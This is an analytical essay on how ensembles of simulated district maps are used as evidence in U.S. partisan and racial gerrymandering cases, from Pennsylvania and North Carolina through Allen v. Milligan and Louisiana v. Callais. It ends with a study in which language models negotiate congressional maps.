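Protecting incumbents in the simulations made the 2011 map's municipal splits look less unusual. The map had ten more splits than any map in the first set, but only two more than the most-split map in the second set, which protected incumbents. Its 13 Republican districts were still far outside the range of both sets.

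Chen said he was "well-over 99.9 percent" certain that a process following traditional criteria would never have produced that result. Counting simulated maps can't justify that much confidence. If 0.6% of all such maps had 13 Republican districts, a random sample of 500 would contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). His better evidence is that every simulated map had at least three fewer Republican districts than the real one.

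Wesley Pegden used the test he had developed with Chikina and Frieze. His program started from the 2011 map and took a random walk of about a trillion small changes, keeping the districts contiguous, compact and equal in population. Of the resulting maps, 99.999999% had less partisan bias than the original, as measured by the mean-median difference. By the √(2ε) rule, a map drawn at random from the walk's target distribution has at most about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being this extreme an outlier.

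Pegden called the map a gross outlier "among the set of all possible districtings of Pennsylvania". Cho, a political scientist who testified for the legislature, quoted this phrase with added emphasis in her reply. The theorem supports only the narrower claim that very few maps are this much more biased than the maps a random walk reaches from them. This suggests that the map was carefully designed but doesn't establish where its bias ranks among all possible maps.

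### What the experts disagreed about

Cho's main objection was that Chen's maps were not a proper random sample. She believed that his program picked a starting precinct at random and then followed a fixed course, and that the share of maps with a given result was therefore not a probability. She also thought that 500 maps were too few and that both experts had left out relevant criteria. These are reasonable things to check about any ensemble, but she hadn't examined either program's code, and Chen and Pegden testified that most of her assumptions about their methods were wrong. The trial judge rejected her criticism of the algorithms, but he accepted that Pegden had not tried to avoid splitting municipalities or to allow for some protection of incumbents.

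Cho did not oppose simulation itself. She later presented results from her own redistricting algorithm as an expert witness in a challenge to Ohio's congressional map, according to Zhang, who worked with her on that case.

The legislature's other expert, Nolan McCarty, disagreed with Chen about how many Republican districts the real map had. Chen added up the votes from six statewide elections in 2008 and 2010 and counted 13. McCarty took each district's vote in the last two presidential elections and compared it with the national result. By this measure, he found no evidence of a Republican advantage and thought Democrats should have won eight seats. He attributed their winning only five to other causes such as candidate quality, incumbency and campaign spending.

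The disagreement matters because eight Democratic seats would leave ten for Republicans, which is within the range of Chen's simulated maps, though a fair comparison would also score those maps by McCarty's method. The judge sided with Chen, whose method had correctly predicted the winner in all 54 congressional races. Because each of the 18 districts elected the same party three times in a row, this is closer to 18 correct predictions than to 54, but it is still better than expecting eight Democratic wins when there were five each time.

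### Which criteria the Pennsylvania courts used

The trial judge believed Chen and found that the legislature had gone beyond nonpartisan criteria to create extra Republican districts. He still recommended rejecting the challenge because, in his view, the law allowed some partisanship and the challengers had to show that there was too much.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reached the opposite result from the same evidence. The state constitution has no explicit criteria for congressional districts, so the court borrowed the ones for state legislative districts: compactness, contiguity, equal population and no unnecessary splits. It ruled that protecting incumbents, preserving old district lines and maintaining the parties' existing balance were "wholly subordinate" to these criteria. Under this ruling, a map that puts the neutral criteria below other aims violates the state constitution,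 regardless of intent.

This made Chen's first set of maps the relevant baseline and meant that his figures on shapes and splits were enough to decide the case. The court used the 13 Republican seats as further evidence of what the legislature had gained by ignoring the criteria.

The court described its criteria as "fundamentally impartial" and wrote that using them "inures to no political party's benefit or detriment". Chen's testimony contradicts the second claim. He said that Republicans have a small natural advantage in Pennsylvania because Democrats live closer together. Criteria that treat the parties alike therefore affect them unequally. In his first set of maps, the mean-median difference ranged from just above zero to 4% in the Republicans' favor, compared with 5.9% for the real map.

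The judges recognized that a map could satisfy the neutral criteria and still be unfair. They expected better software to make such maps possible, and left open whether voters could challenge maps of this kind. They did not need to decide that question for the 2011 map, because the legislature had not even followed those criteria.

### North Carolina: how many Republican seats were normal

After a court struck down a North Carolina congressional map with very irregular districts, the state replaced it with one that scored much better on compactness but had similar partisan effects, according to *Free Elections in the Free State*. The committee behind the new map, adopted in 2016, listed "Partisan Advantage" among its official criteria and aimed to elect ten Republicans and three Democrats. Because the committee had stated its intent openly, the simulations were needed mainly to measure the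 map's partisan effect.

Chen generated three sets of 1,000 maps using all the committee's criteria except the partisan one. Jonathan Mattingly, a mathematician at Duke University, had a program draw more than 150,000 maps and discard any that broke his limits, which left 24,518. District populations could deviate by at most 0.1%. The districts had to be contiguous and reasonably compact, with few split counties and precincts. To comply with the Voting Rights Act, one district needed a Black voting-age population of at least 40%, and another needed at least 33.5%.

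The table shows results for Mattingly's maps and for Chen's first set, which did not protect incumbents.

| Maps | Votes used | Most common number of Republican seats | Share of maps matching the 2016 map's seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 7 statewide elections | 7 (46% of maps) | 0% |
| Chen | 20 statewide elections | 6 (53%) | 0% |
| Mattingly | 2012 congressional election | 7 (40%) | 0.4% |
| Mattingly | 2016 congressional election | 8 (55%) | 0.7% |

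The typical number of Republican seats could therefore be six, seven or eight, depending mostly on which votes the expert used. The real map was far from typical on either set of votes, giving Republicans ten seats on the 2016 votes and nine on the 2012 votes.

In *Quantifying Gerrymandering in North Carolina* (Herschlag, Kang and colleagues, 2018), Mattingly's team took most of its criteria from a 2015 bill that passed the state House but never became law. The team acknowledged that the bill has no rule for when a district is too irregular, or for whether maps that follow the criteria more closely should be more likely to be sampled. They concluded that "there is no 'correct' choice" of target distribution, and reported that their results barely changed when they tried others.

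Herschlag and colleagues also tested a map drawn by a bipartisan panel of retired judges. It produced the second most common result in the ensemble on both the 2012 and 2016 votes. Across a range of statewide and congressional elections, it elected between four and six Democrats as the Democratic vote rose from 43.7% to 51.6%. The legislature's map elected three in nearly all of them. To see why, they ranked the districts from most Republican to most Democratic. The Democratic share rises gradually in a typical simulated map, but in the 2016 map it jumps between the tenth and eleventh districts, because the legislature had packed Democrats into the last three and left Republicans with safe majorities elsewhere.

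A federal trial court found 12 of the 13 districts unconstitutional. In June 2019, the U.S. Supreme Court threw out that judgment by five votes to four in *Rucho v. Common Cause*. The majority described the maps as blatant examples of partisanship but held that federal courts cannot decide partisan gerrymandering claims.

### Can a state's own criteria be the baseline?

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court's four dissenters, argued that ensembles had solved the problem of finding a neutral baseline. In her view, a judge doesn't need a personal theory of fair representation. The state chooses its criteria, the program shows what maps those criteria normally produce, and the judge measures how far the state departed from those maps to help a party.

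Kagan compared two states where Republicans get about 35% of the vote. In Massachusetts they are spread evenly, so ordinary maps give them no seats in Congress. In Maryland they are concentrated in two areas, and Democrats had redrawn one of these to take a seat from them. A judge who wanted proportional representation would object to the results in both states, but under Kagan's test only Maryland's map would be suspect.

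Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the limit on partisanship "should not turn on criteria offered by the gerrymanderers themselves". Different criteria could move the median of the ensemble toward one party, so the same map could be legal or illegal depending on the mapmakers' stated goals. Even with an agreed baseline, he argued, the Constitution provides no standard for how far from the median is too far.

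Roberts is right that the choice of criteria can change the baseline. In the simulations described earlier, giving more weight to whole counties or to communities of interest changed how many seats each party would typically win. Kagan accepted this and saw it as an advantage, because states are entitled to choose among nonpartisan criteria. Her answer works if a legislature picks its criteria for nonpartisan reasons, but a legislature that expected this test could adopt criteria that made its preferred map look typical. Courts applying Kagan's test would also examine intent, but proof of bad intent would not help challengers if the baseline already included the map's partisan effect.

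Her claim that the state "selected its own fairness baseline" also leaves out a decision. North Carolina's official criteria included partisan advantage, and someone had to remove it before running the program. This was right, because simulated maps can be used to measure the effect of partisanship only if they are drawn without it. But a judge has to decide which of a state's aims count as partisan, and protecting incumbents is harder to classify than seeking partisan advantage.

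Roberts's objection that baselines vary is weaker against the map he was judging. Changing the experts' criteria and election data moved the most common result by two seats at most, and none of these changes made ten Republican seats typical. Variation among baselines doesn't justify a map that is extreme under every reasonable one. Kagan made a similar point about the question of degree, writing "This much is too much" about a map that favored Republicans more than any of Chen's 3,000 simulated maps did.

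Her answer settles that case but provides no rule for later ones. North Carolina's state House map from later in 2019, which was based on a lottery, would pass a 95% cutoff against one set of Chen's simulations (94.6%) but fail it against the other (97.8%). Any such cutoff would also reject some maps that nobody had rigged, since a rule against being in the most Republican 5% of an ensemble would reject about one in 20 maps drawn at random by the same program.

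A court would also have to decide whether to measure how rare a map's result is or how many extra seats it gives a party. On the 2016 votes, the North Carolina map gave Republicans more seats than over 99% of Mattingly's maps did, but only two more than the most common result. In a large legislature, a map's result could be just as rare while the extra seats made up a much smaller share of the total. It makes sense to require both rarity and a minimum seat gain, but statistics can't determine the thresholds.

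Judges have set this kind of threshold before. Courts normally accept state legislative maps with population gaps below 10%, a figure that doesn't appear in the Constitution. Roberts thought the comparison failed because equal population is simple arithmetic, while the Constitution has no measure of fairness to parties. He has a point about the measure, but his argument doesn't show that judges are unable to choose a cutoff. The justices' underlying disagreement was over whether judges have the authority to choose one, and an ensemble of simulated maps can't settle that question.

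Roberts also doubted that judges could predict whether a gerrymander would last. Two years after Pennsylvania Democrats lost a challenge to an earlier congressional map, they went from a 12–7 minority to an 11–8 majority under it. Kagan thought that better data had made such failures unlikely, except in "the most titanic shifts in the political tides". An outlier analysis doesn't require predicting whether a gerrymander will last, because it compares the seats that different maps would have produced from votes already cast.

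### North Carolina's state courts change their answer

Roberts suggested that voters could turn to state courts and state laws. Kagan asked how state judges could find a workable standard if federal judges could not, noting that Pennsylvania's judges had relied on a clause requiring little more than "free and equal" elections.

North Carolina's Supreme Court ruled both ways on partisan gerrymandering in just over a year. After the 2020 census, the legislature drew new congressional and state legislative maps, and challengers again used simulated maps as evidence against them. In February 2022, in *Harper v. Hall*, the court struck the maps down as partisan gerrymanders. That December, it also rejected the legislature's replacement map for the state Senate.

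Elections that November had given Republicans a majority on the court, and the new majority agreed to rehear the case. On April 28, 2023, the court overturned the earlier rulings in a 5–2 party-line vote, as Democracy Docket's *North Carolina Supreme Court GOP Majority Permits Partisan Gerrymandering, Reversing Prior Decisions* (2023) reports. The majority found "no judicially manageable standard" for partisan gerrymandering claims (quoted in Michigan Public, 2023). According to PBS's *North Carolina Supreme Court vacates state’s congressional, legislative maps* (2023), it threw out both the original maps and the ones the state had used in 2022, clearing the way for the legislature to draw new ones.

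The new majority reversed the earlier decision because it thought courts should not decide the question, however unusual the maps were. It did not find that the simulations were wrong. The State Democracy Research Initiative's *Supreme Court of North Carolina 2023 Review and 2024 Preview* notes that Chief Justice Paul Newby's opinion closely followed the dissents from the first round and relied on *Rucho*.

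Doyle (2026) criticizes the decision as an obstacle to self-government and examines the effect of electing judges. The party-line vote is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that either majority acted in bad faith, because judges of different parties often hold different views about the role of courts. It shows that ensemble evidence can't protect voters if the majority that accepts it can lose control of the court at the next election.

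### Judges decide what counts as normal

Utah's courts faced a similar choice in 2025. Three experts' ensembles gave very different baselines for the same map, and Judge Gibson relied on Chen's. By contrast, *Free Elections in the Free State* points out that nobody presented an ensemble in a recent challenge to New Hampshire's state Senate and Executive Council districts.

In the cases that did use ensembles, judges had to decide which criteria described a normal map. Pennsylvania's highest court ranked compactness above protecting incumbents. The federal trial court in North Carolina accepted baselines that left out partisan advantage, and Gibson followed criteria that Utah's voters had written. A simulation could not have made these decisions, but once a judge has made them, it can show in detail what kinds of maps the criteria produce, and the other side's expert can check the result.

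Chen's second set of Pennsylvania maps is a good model for handling the disagreement. He added a criterion that the legislature might have used to defend its map and ran the program again. If a map is still extreme under each side's reasonable criteria, the court doesn't have to choose between them. If it is extreme under only some of them, the judge's choice of criteria decides the case, and the judge should explain that choice in the ruling.

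## Race-blind algorithms and the Voting Rights Act

Experts who test for partisan gerrymandering leave party out of their simulations, and they can leave out race in the same way. But federal law has long required states to consider race to some extent when they draw districts, and has also limited how much, so a race-blind map is less obviously the right comparison. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to adopt a race-blind baseline in 2023. In 2026 it adopted a different baseline, which leaves out race but includes any partisan goals the state has.

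### What Section 2 prohibits

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act originally repeated the Constitution's ban on denying the vote because of race. In *Mobile v. Bolden* (1980), four justices read it as covering only deliberate discrimination. Congress responded in 1982 by extending Section 2 to any practice that "results in" such a denial. A state now violates Section 2 if members of a racial group have "less opportunity than other members of the electorate" to take part in politics and elect the representatives they want. As a compromise, Congress added that no group has a right to seats in proportion to its population.

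*Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986) turned this into a test for maps. Minority voters who challenged a map had to show that:

1. they were numerous and compact enough to be a majority in a reasonably drawn district;
2. they mostly supported the same candidates;
3. white voters usually voted as a bloc and defeated those candidates.

If they succeeded, a court looked at the "totality of circumstances", such as the state's history of discrimination, to decide whether politics was equally open to them.

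Justice Elena Kagan gives a simple example in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). In a state with a long history of discrimination, a round county that is 90% Black forms one congressional district. The five districts around it are 90% white. Black residents vote heavily for Democrats and white residents for Republicans. The legislature then cuts the county into six pie slices and adds one to each of six new districts. If the slices are equal and everyone who isn't white is Black, each new district is about 23% Black, and Black voters can't win any of them. Under *Gingles* this was a clear violation, since the old district shows that a reasonable majority-Black district is possible.

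Most cases are harder because "less opportunity" is a comparison, and the law doesn't specify a baseline. For more than thirty years, courts compared the share of districts a group could win with its share of the population. A group that already had roughly proportional representation usually lost in court.

### The race-blind proposal

In *Gonzalez v. City of Aurora* (2008), federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook asked, "Diluted relative to what benchmark?" He suggested having a computer draw a hundred or a thousand compact maps without using race. By his test, if the real map had about as many minority-controlled districts as the computer-drawn maps, it did not dilute anyone's vote. If it had fewer than most of them, a court could reasonably conclude that it did.

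In *The Race-Blind Future of Voting Rights*, Chen and Stephanopoulos (2021) tested this idea on the lower houses of almost all states with sizable minority populations. For each state, they generated 1,000 maps that did at least as well as the real one on criteria such as equal population, compactness and keeping counties whole. The program used no data on race or party. They then counted the opportunity districts, using estimates of how each racial group had voted. A district counted if the minority's preferred party had a majority and minority voters outnumbered other voters within that party.

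Most real maps had more opportunity districts than the typical race-blind simulation. The difference was large in much of the Deep South, so Easterbrook's baseline would let states there eliminate many of these districts. In a few Border South states, the real map had fewer than the simulations, so minority voters could still sue under his test. The simulated opportunity districts also tended to have smaller minority populations than the real ones, which suggests that real maps often pack minority voters more than necessary.

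To measure the effect on the parties, Chen and Stephanopoulos generated another 1,000 maps per state that also ignored party but had as many opportunity districts as the state's real map. Comparing the two sets showed that Republicans would gain from race-blind maps in the Deep South, while little would change elsewhere. Many academics had expected Democrats to benefit, on the theory that opportunity districts pack Democratic voters.

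Duchin and Spencer (2021), in *Models, Race, and the Law*, replied to Chen and Stephanopoulos that "computers only do what you tell them to do". They tried to replicate the work and reported that its measure of opportunity "failed every check of robustness". They also accused Chen and Stephanopoulos of taking shortcuts in building their ensembles and of misusing them.

The measure could be fragile because ballots are secret, so analysts have to infer each group's votes from precinct totals. Suppose 40% of a district's voters are Black, and 90% of them vote Democratic. If analysts estimate that 25% of the other voters do too, they will calculate a Democratic share of 51% (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.25) and count the district as an opportunity district. If the true figure is 20%, Democrats get 48% and the district shouldn't count. Race-blind maps are especially vulnerable to such errors because their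 opportunity districts have smaller minority populations. A legal baseline built this way would depend on a statistical model as well as on the decision to ignore race.

### Why the Court refused Alabama's benchmark

Alabama is about 26% Black and has seven congressional districts. Its 2021 map had one Black-majority district, and the next most heavily Black district was 29% Black. When Black voters sued for another district they could win, the state argued that its map should be compared with the median or average number of majority-minority districts in millions of race-blind maps. In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected this argument and upheld the challenge.

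The Court's main reason was that Section 2 concerns effects. A race-blind benchmark could show that a state had an innocent explanation for its map, but the map might still leave minority voters with less opportunity. Four justices added that the challengers' example maps could take race into account, since the maps were meant to show that another majority-minority district was possible. Murray (2026), in *False Conflict*, notes that the ruling was surprising because a clear majority of the justices favors a colorblind reading of the Constitution.

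The Court also objected that two million computer-drawn maps were few compared with the "trillion trillions" that were possible, and that judges could not referee a contest between programs without knowing "where the finish line is". In *Redistricting After Callais*, a study for the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, Ford and Spiwak (2026) answer that the number of possible maps doesn't matter, just as a poll of a thousand people can represent a country of millions. They are right about the arithmetic. If 70% of 10,000 independent maps have some feature, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000), or less than half a percentage point, however many maps are possible. This assumes that the program samples properly. Ford and Spiwak also acknowledge that the real limitation is the specification, so the Court's worry about the finish line is harder to dismiss.

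### Separating race from politics

*Milligan* was about vote dilution, the claim that a map gives a group less opportunity. Voters can also bring a racial gerrymandering claim if they object to the state sorting people by race, whether or not anyone loses influence. This second claim depends on the state's purpose, so challengers have to show that race rather than politics explains the lines.

In *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), the Supreme Court applied this requirement to simulations, faulting those that ignored politics because an algorithm can "easily" control for partisan preferences. The criticism is statistically sound because Black voters mostly support Democrats. A map that packs Democrats will therefore look like an outlier in an ensemble that ignores both race and party, even if the mapmaker never considered race. Tokaji (2025) describes *Alexander*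 as making intentional discrimination harder to prove, and points out that *Milligan* had left Section 2 open to a later challenge because the law has no end date.

*Abbott v. League of United Latin American Citizens* (2025) made it riskier to sue without an alternative map. If challengers can't produce one that achieves the state's political goals without the racial effect, judges should draw a "dispositive or near-dispositive" inference against them. The Court reasoned that computers make such a map easy to find if one exists.

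In many places, however, it may not be possible to separate race from party. Ford and Spiwak found a correlation of 0.94 between the Black and Democratic shares in Alabama. When the correlation is this high, simulations can't reliably show which of the two motivated a mapmaker. The side with the burden of proof will then usually lose, and in *Alexander* the Supreme Court placed that burden on the challengers.

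### The algorithm in *Callais*

Louisiana is about one-third Black, but only one of the six congressional districts in its 2022 map had a Black majority. After a federal judge found that the map probably violated Section 2, the legislature drew a second majority-Black district that ran about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. It chose this shape to protect three powerful Republicans in Congress, Mike Johnson, Steve Scalise and Julia Letlow. Other voters then sued, calling the new district a racial gerrymander. On April 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with them, 6–3. It held that complying with Section 2 can justify using race, but that Section 2, correctly read, had never required the second district.

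Justice Samuel Alito reached this result by redefining the baseline. Section 2 compares minority voters with "other members of the electorate", so he asked what chance a randomly selected voter has of electing a preferred candidate. That depends on who else is in the district, and therefore on the state's criteria. He then asked readers to imagine those criteria as the parameters of an algorithm. The algorithm must draw the right number of districts with nearly equal populations. The legislature can add any other lawful aims and rank them as it likes. It might preserve the old map, keep counties whole, require compactness, protect some or all incumbents, or help one party. A voter's opportunity is whatever results from that combination of criteria, and a minority voter is entitled to "nothing less and nothing more."

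In the toy state of 25 voters, suppose the ten Red voters belong to a racial minority and the fifteen Blue voters to the majority. If the legislature wants Blue to win all five seats, it must put three Blue voters and two Red voters in each district. Every map that meets this goal gives the minority no seats, so under Alito's definition the minority has as much opportunity as it is entitled to, even though it makes up 40% of the voters and some compact maps would give it two or three seats.

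The Court kept the *Gingles* test in name but changed what challengers must prove. They may not use race as a criterion when drawing their example maps. The maps must also achieve all the state's lawful goals, including a target number of seats for a party or a specific margin of victory for an incumbent, just as well as the state's own map does. Evidence of bloc voting must control for party. The original *Gingles* case would still meet this requirement, because white Democrats there refused to support Black candidates in their own party's primaries. The totality-of-circumstances inquiry must focus on present-day intentional discrimination.

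By these standards, the challengers to Louisiana's 2022 map had failed. Their preferred map put Letlow in a district with more than twice as many registered Democrats as Republicans. The trial judge had found that the map protected incumbents because none would have to run against another, but Alito replied that an incumbent who is going to lose is not protected.

Alito's justification begins with the Fifteenth Amendment, which bans only intentional discrimination. Congress may enforce that ban but may not change what it prohibits, so in his view Section 2 can apply only where the circumstances strongly suggest intent. A claim is still possible, because a court can infer a racial motive if a state's own criteria produce many maps with majority-minority districts and the state rejects them all without a legitimate reason. Alito was also concerned that, because federal courts can't hear partisan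 gerrymandering claims after *Rucho*, a party could bring the same complaint as a claim about race where race and party overlap. That concern is reasonable, since a new Black-majority district in Louisiana almost certainly means a new Democratic seat.

The majority said it had not overruled *Milligan*, decided only three years earlier. In its view, *Milligan* did not decide whether challengers must separate race from politics, because Alabama had never defended its map as partisan.

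### Kagan's dissent

Kagan argues that the majority has restored the intent test that Congress rejected in 1982. Congress had good reason to reject it, because officials can nearly always find a nonracial explanation for what they do. After Reconstruction, Louisiana adopted voting rules that did not mention race, and the number of registered Black voters fell from 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

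She returns to the round county to show how the new test works. If the legislature says it cut up the county to get six safe Republican seats, the challengers' map must have six too. No map with a Black-majority district can do that, so the challengers lose at the first step. The state's goal doesn't have to be partisan. If Black, Hispanic and white Democrats in Harlem prefer different candidates, the legislature can explain lines that favor one group by saying it wanted to protect an incumbent or keep the old district together.

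She finds the other requirements just as self-defeating. Challengers must show that a majority-minority district is possible, but may not use race to draw one. They must show that racial groups vote differently after controlling for party, even though most of those voters express their preferences by choosing a party. The opinion also leaves unclear what counts as using race. For example, an analyst could generate a million maps without racial data and then pick the one with the most Black-majority districts, and that map might or might not be acceptable.

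Kagan's constitutional argument relies on *City of Rome v. United States* (1980), which allowed Congress to ban practices with discriminatory effects in order to prevent intentional discrimination. *Milligan* had confirmed this. She also argues that Section 2 is not outdated, because it applies only where a minority is geographically concentrated and voting is still polarized. It stops applying as those conditions disappear, and successful claims have declined every decade. She adds that the Court in *Rucho* called partisan gerrymandering incompatible with democratic principles, so the decision is a poor reason to protect the practice at the expense of minority voters.

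The majority denies requiring proof of intent and says that a strong inference is enough. It also points out that Kagan herself wrote an opinion requiring challengers to "disentangle race from politics". She answers that the opinion came in a racial gerrymandering case, where purpose is the whole issue. She has the better reading of the 1982 law. Congress compared minority voters' opportunities with those of other voters, while Alito compares them with what the state's criteria produce. If the criteria themselves ensure that the minority loses, courts using his comparison can't detect it. But under her reading, courts protecting Black voters will often move seats to Democrats, which she accepts more readily than the majority does.

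### A Louisiana map that used votes instead of race

Three Louisiana mathematics and computer science professors had offered the Court a way to avoid part of this conflict. Their 2025 brief, written with some of the lawyers behind Wisconsin's Wright map, presented a map from an optimizer that grouped precincts by past election results. The team used racial data only to work out which candidates each racial group preferred.

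The map had no Black-majority district. Its New Orleans district was 43.8% Black and its Baton Rouge district 45.3%, but Black voters could win both because they were more united than white voters and had some support from other voters. The brief tested the map on 19 statewide elections from 2012 to 2021 in which at least 85% of Black voters backed one candidate. That candidate carried the New Orleans district every time and the Baton Rouge district 14 times. The map split only seven of Louisiana's 64 parishes (its counties). Donald Trump had won more than 63% of the 2024 vote in each district where Johnson, Scalise and Letlow would run.

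This is good evidence that a map can protect minority voters without a racial quota, and that Letlow's seat was not a real obstacle to a second opportunity district. The map may not have satisfied *Callais*, though, because the team used race to identify the preferred candidates and the map would probably elect four Republicans and two Democrats. A legislature that wanted five Republicans could make that its goal, which this map would not meet.

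### What simulations of *Callais* predict

*Weakening the Voting Rights Act reduces minority representation and electoral competition* (Kenny, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the decision's effect on the U.S. House. It defines a minority-opportunity district as one that usually elects a Democrat and where more than 35% of adults belong to a minority. It uses three kinds of simulated maps: nonpartisan maps that follow the old Voting Rights Act rules, nonpartisan maps that ignore race, and gerrymanders that ignore the old rules. For the gerrymanders, it uses short bursts to find as many safe seats as possible for the party in control of each state, where a safe seat is one in which that party won at least 53% of the two-party presidential vote in 2024.

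| Comparison | Change in minority-opportunity districts |
|---|---|
| Race-blind nonpartisan maps against nonpartisan maps under the old rules | −1.9 |
| All-out gerrymanders against race-blind nonpartisan maps | −13.1 |
| All-out gerrymanders against "existing levels" | −15.0 |

Ignoring race in nonpartisan maps also gave Republicans about 1.1 more seats on average, though this estimate is very uncertain. The loss of minority districts was small because many minority communities are so concentrated that ordinary criteria keep them together. Black voters did worse in Alabama, Mississippi and Louisiana, which supports Chen and Stephanopoulos's finding about the Deep South. But they did better in Michigan, Washington and California, where race-blind maps sometimes created districts that several minority groups could win together.

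The 13.1 figure does not isolate the effect of *Callais*, because the two sets of maps also differ in partisanship. The right comparison would be with maps gerrymandered as much as the old rules allowed. States were already gerrymandering before the decision, so some of the 13.1 districts might have disappeared without it.

The 15.0 figure is also hard to interpret. Kenny and colleagues describe it as a loss of roughly half, but a table in their appendix counts 148 Democratic districts with minority populations above 35% under the real 2022 maps and 137 under the gerrymanders, a drop of about 7%. Since 15.0 is the sum of 1.9 and 13.1, "existing levels" may refer to maps simulated under the old rules rather than to the real ones.

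They also estimate that all-out gerrymandering would eliminate 24 competitive seats, but they don't say which maps they are comparing. In the appendix, the number of districts where Democrats have between 45% and 55% of the vote falls by 33, from 92 under the 2022 maps to 59. The exact number of competitive seats lost is therefore uncertain, but it is large by either count.

These losses might not show up in the balance between the parties. The appendix gives Republicans an expected 228 seats under the 2022 maps and 226 if every state gerrymanders as hard as it can. Democrats could gain in states like Illinois, New York and California by spreading out voters whom the old rules kept together. If legal barriers keep Arizona, Colorado, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington from gerrymandering, the expected Republican total is 239. These are forecasts of what mapmakers could do, and some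 legislatures will decline. But Tennessee's legislature has already broken up a majority-minority district in Memphis and openly said its reasons were partisan.

### Alabama without race

As another baseline, Ford and Spiwak generated 100,000 congressional maps of Alabama that followed the state's mandatory criteria, such as compactness and keeping counties whole, without using data on race or party. They left out the optional goal of preserving old districts because those districts might reflect earlier decisions about race. Their result depends heavily on what they count.

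| Type of district | Maps with at least one | Maps with two |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% Black | 0.002% | 0% |
| At least 47% Black | 0.069% | 0% |
| Democratic-leaning | 75.3% | 4.2% |

Ford and Spiwak conclude that a race-neutral process almost never gives Black voters a district where they can elect their preferred candidates. That follows only if such a district must be close to half Black. One of their example maps has a Birmingham district that is 36.7% Black and 52.7% Democratic, and they estimate that about nine in ten Black Alabamians vote Democratic. With equal turnout, Black voters would supply 33 of those 52.7 percentage points, or 63% of the Democratic vote, and could probably choose the party's nominee. Chen and Stephanopoulos would count this as an opportunity district, as would Kenny and colleagues, but Ford and Spiwak would not.

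Ford and Spiwak also argue that all three of Alabama's recent maps favor Black voters in one respect. In each map, the combined Black share of the two most heavily Black districts is far above what race-blind maps produce. The two shares were 54.1% and 29.1% in the 2021 map, 50.7% and 39.9% in the map the legislature drew in 2023, and 50.7% and 47.3% in a court-ordered map, which the Supreme Court let the state replace with the 2023 map in June 2026. The high totals are good evidence that the mapmakers considered race, but a high total doesn't mean more representation. The 2021 map had a total of 83.2 and one district that Black voters could win. One of Ford and Spiwak's race-blind maps has a total of 80.3, but Democrats win both districts because the map splits that total almost evenly.

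About a quarter of the race-blind maps would give Republicans all seven seats. Ford and Spiwak say that Alabama's Republicans therefore don't need blatant gerrymandering, since they can pick one of these maps. Picking one in order to win all seven seats would still be partisan, but an outlier test would not detect it.

### What each baseline settles

The same state can look generous or unfair to Black voters depending on the baseline.

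| Baseline | Seats for Black voters' candidates in Alabama, out of 7 | What determines the number |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 1.86 | The size of the group |
| *Gingles* before 2026 | 2, under the court-ordered map | Whether a reasonable district is possible where voting is polarized |
| Maps blind to race and party | Usually 1, or 0 if only Black-majority districts count | Where people live, and the definition of opportunity |
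| *Callais* | 0, if the legislature wants a Republican sweep | The legislature's goals |

Supporters of race-blind maps think the government should treat voters as individuals and not assume that people of one race think alike. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in 2006, "It is a sordid business, this divvying us up by race." Supporters can also point out that a race-blind rule avoids packing minority voters to reach an arbitrary 50% share of a district, encourages candidates to build coalitions across racial lines, and can still expose a state that cracks a minority community for no good reason.

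Opponents answer that where people live is partly a result of past discrimination, so a program that ignores race will carry some of that discrimination's effects into the map. Such a program also favors minorities who live close together. Rural Black voters in Alabama are scattered among heavily Republican white neighbors and can lose every election under a map that nobody designed to hurt them. By the argument from *Gaffney*, a legislature that adopts the map after seeing this result has chosen it. Whether the result is acceptable depends on whether political equality means applying the same procedure to everyone or giving each group a realistic chance to win.

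The arguments for ignoring race don't justify the baseline in *Callais*, which also lets the state include its partisan goals. Kagan sees the same mistaken logic in Alabama's benchmark and the new rules, because both excuse a map that has a nonracial explanation. In her example, however, the benchmark and the rules would probably lead to opposite results. A program that ignored race and party and favored compact districts and whole counties would usually keep together a round county with the population of one district. Easterbrook's test would count against a legislature that split the county. Under *Callais*, the legislature would win by including six safe Republican seats among its goals.

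## Experiments with AI systems given contested objectives

A conventional redistricting program follows its specification literally. Language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, can interpret instructions in ordinary English and fill in what the instructions leave out. This could help with criteria that are hard to write as formulas, such as keeping communities of interest together, but it also means that the model makes some of the choices.

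### Language models negotiate a map

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agentmandering*, had language models play the two parties in a negotiation over congressional districts. They used a protocol called Choose-and-Freeze, which Wesley Pegden and two colleagues proposed in 2017:

1. A ReCom program generates 100 maps of the part of the state that has no final districts yet.
2. One party's model chooses one of these maps.
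3. The other party's model freezes one district from it, which becomes final.
4. The models swap roles and start again with the remaining land.

Each model gets a profile of the state's voters and instructions to maximize its party's advantage. In the toy state, suppose Red's model chooses the mixed plan, which gives Red three of the five seats. Blue's model could then freeze district E, which Blue wins by four votes to one, instead of D, where Blue wastes more votes by winning all five. That leaves nine Red voters and eleven Blue voters for the other four districts, and Blue chooses the next map.

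This protocol is attractive because the parties don't have to agree on a definition of a fair result. Each pursues its own interest, and the other side's moves limit what it can get. Pegden's team proved that the protocol is fair under certain assumptions, but the proof may not cover this version, in which a party can choose only from 100 maps drawn by a sampler that favors compact shapes.

Li and colleagues ran the negotiation for every state with more than one district and gave detailed results for seven swing states, using votes from the 2020 presidential election. Their main measure, "Unfairness", is the share of residents whose preferred party lost in their district. In Pennsylvania it was 0.348 for the negotiated maps, compared with 0.366 for ordinary ReCom maps and 0.361 for the existing map. The negotiated maps had lower Unfairness than the ReCom maps in all seven states and lower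 Unfairness than the existing maps in all but Nevada.

Whether that makes them fairer depends on the measure. If turnout is equal, the share of people on the losing side is

Unfairness = ½ − average margin of victory

where the margin is the winner's vote share minus one half. A map with less Unfairness is therefore a map with safer seats. In Pennsylvania, the improvement over ReCom means that the average winner's share rose from about 63.4% to 65.2%. Someone who wanted competitive elections would call this a step backward.

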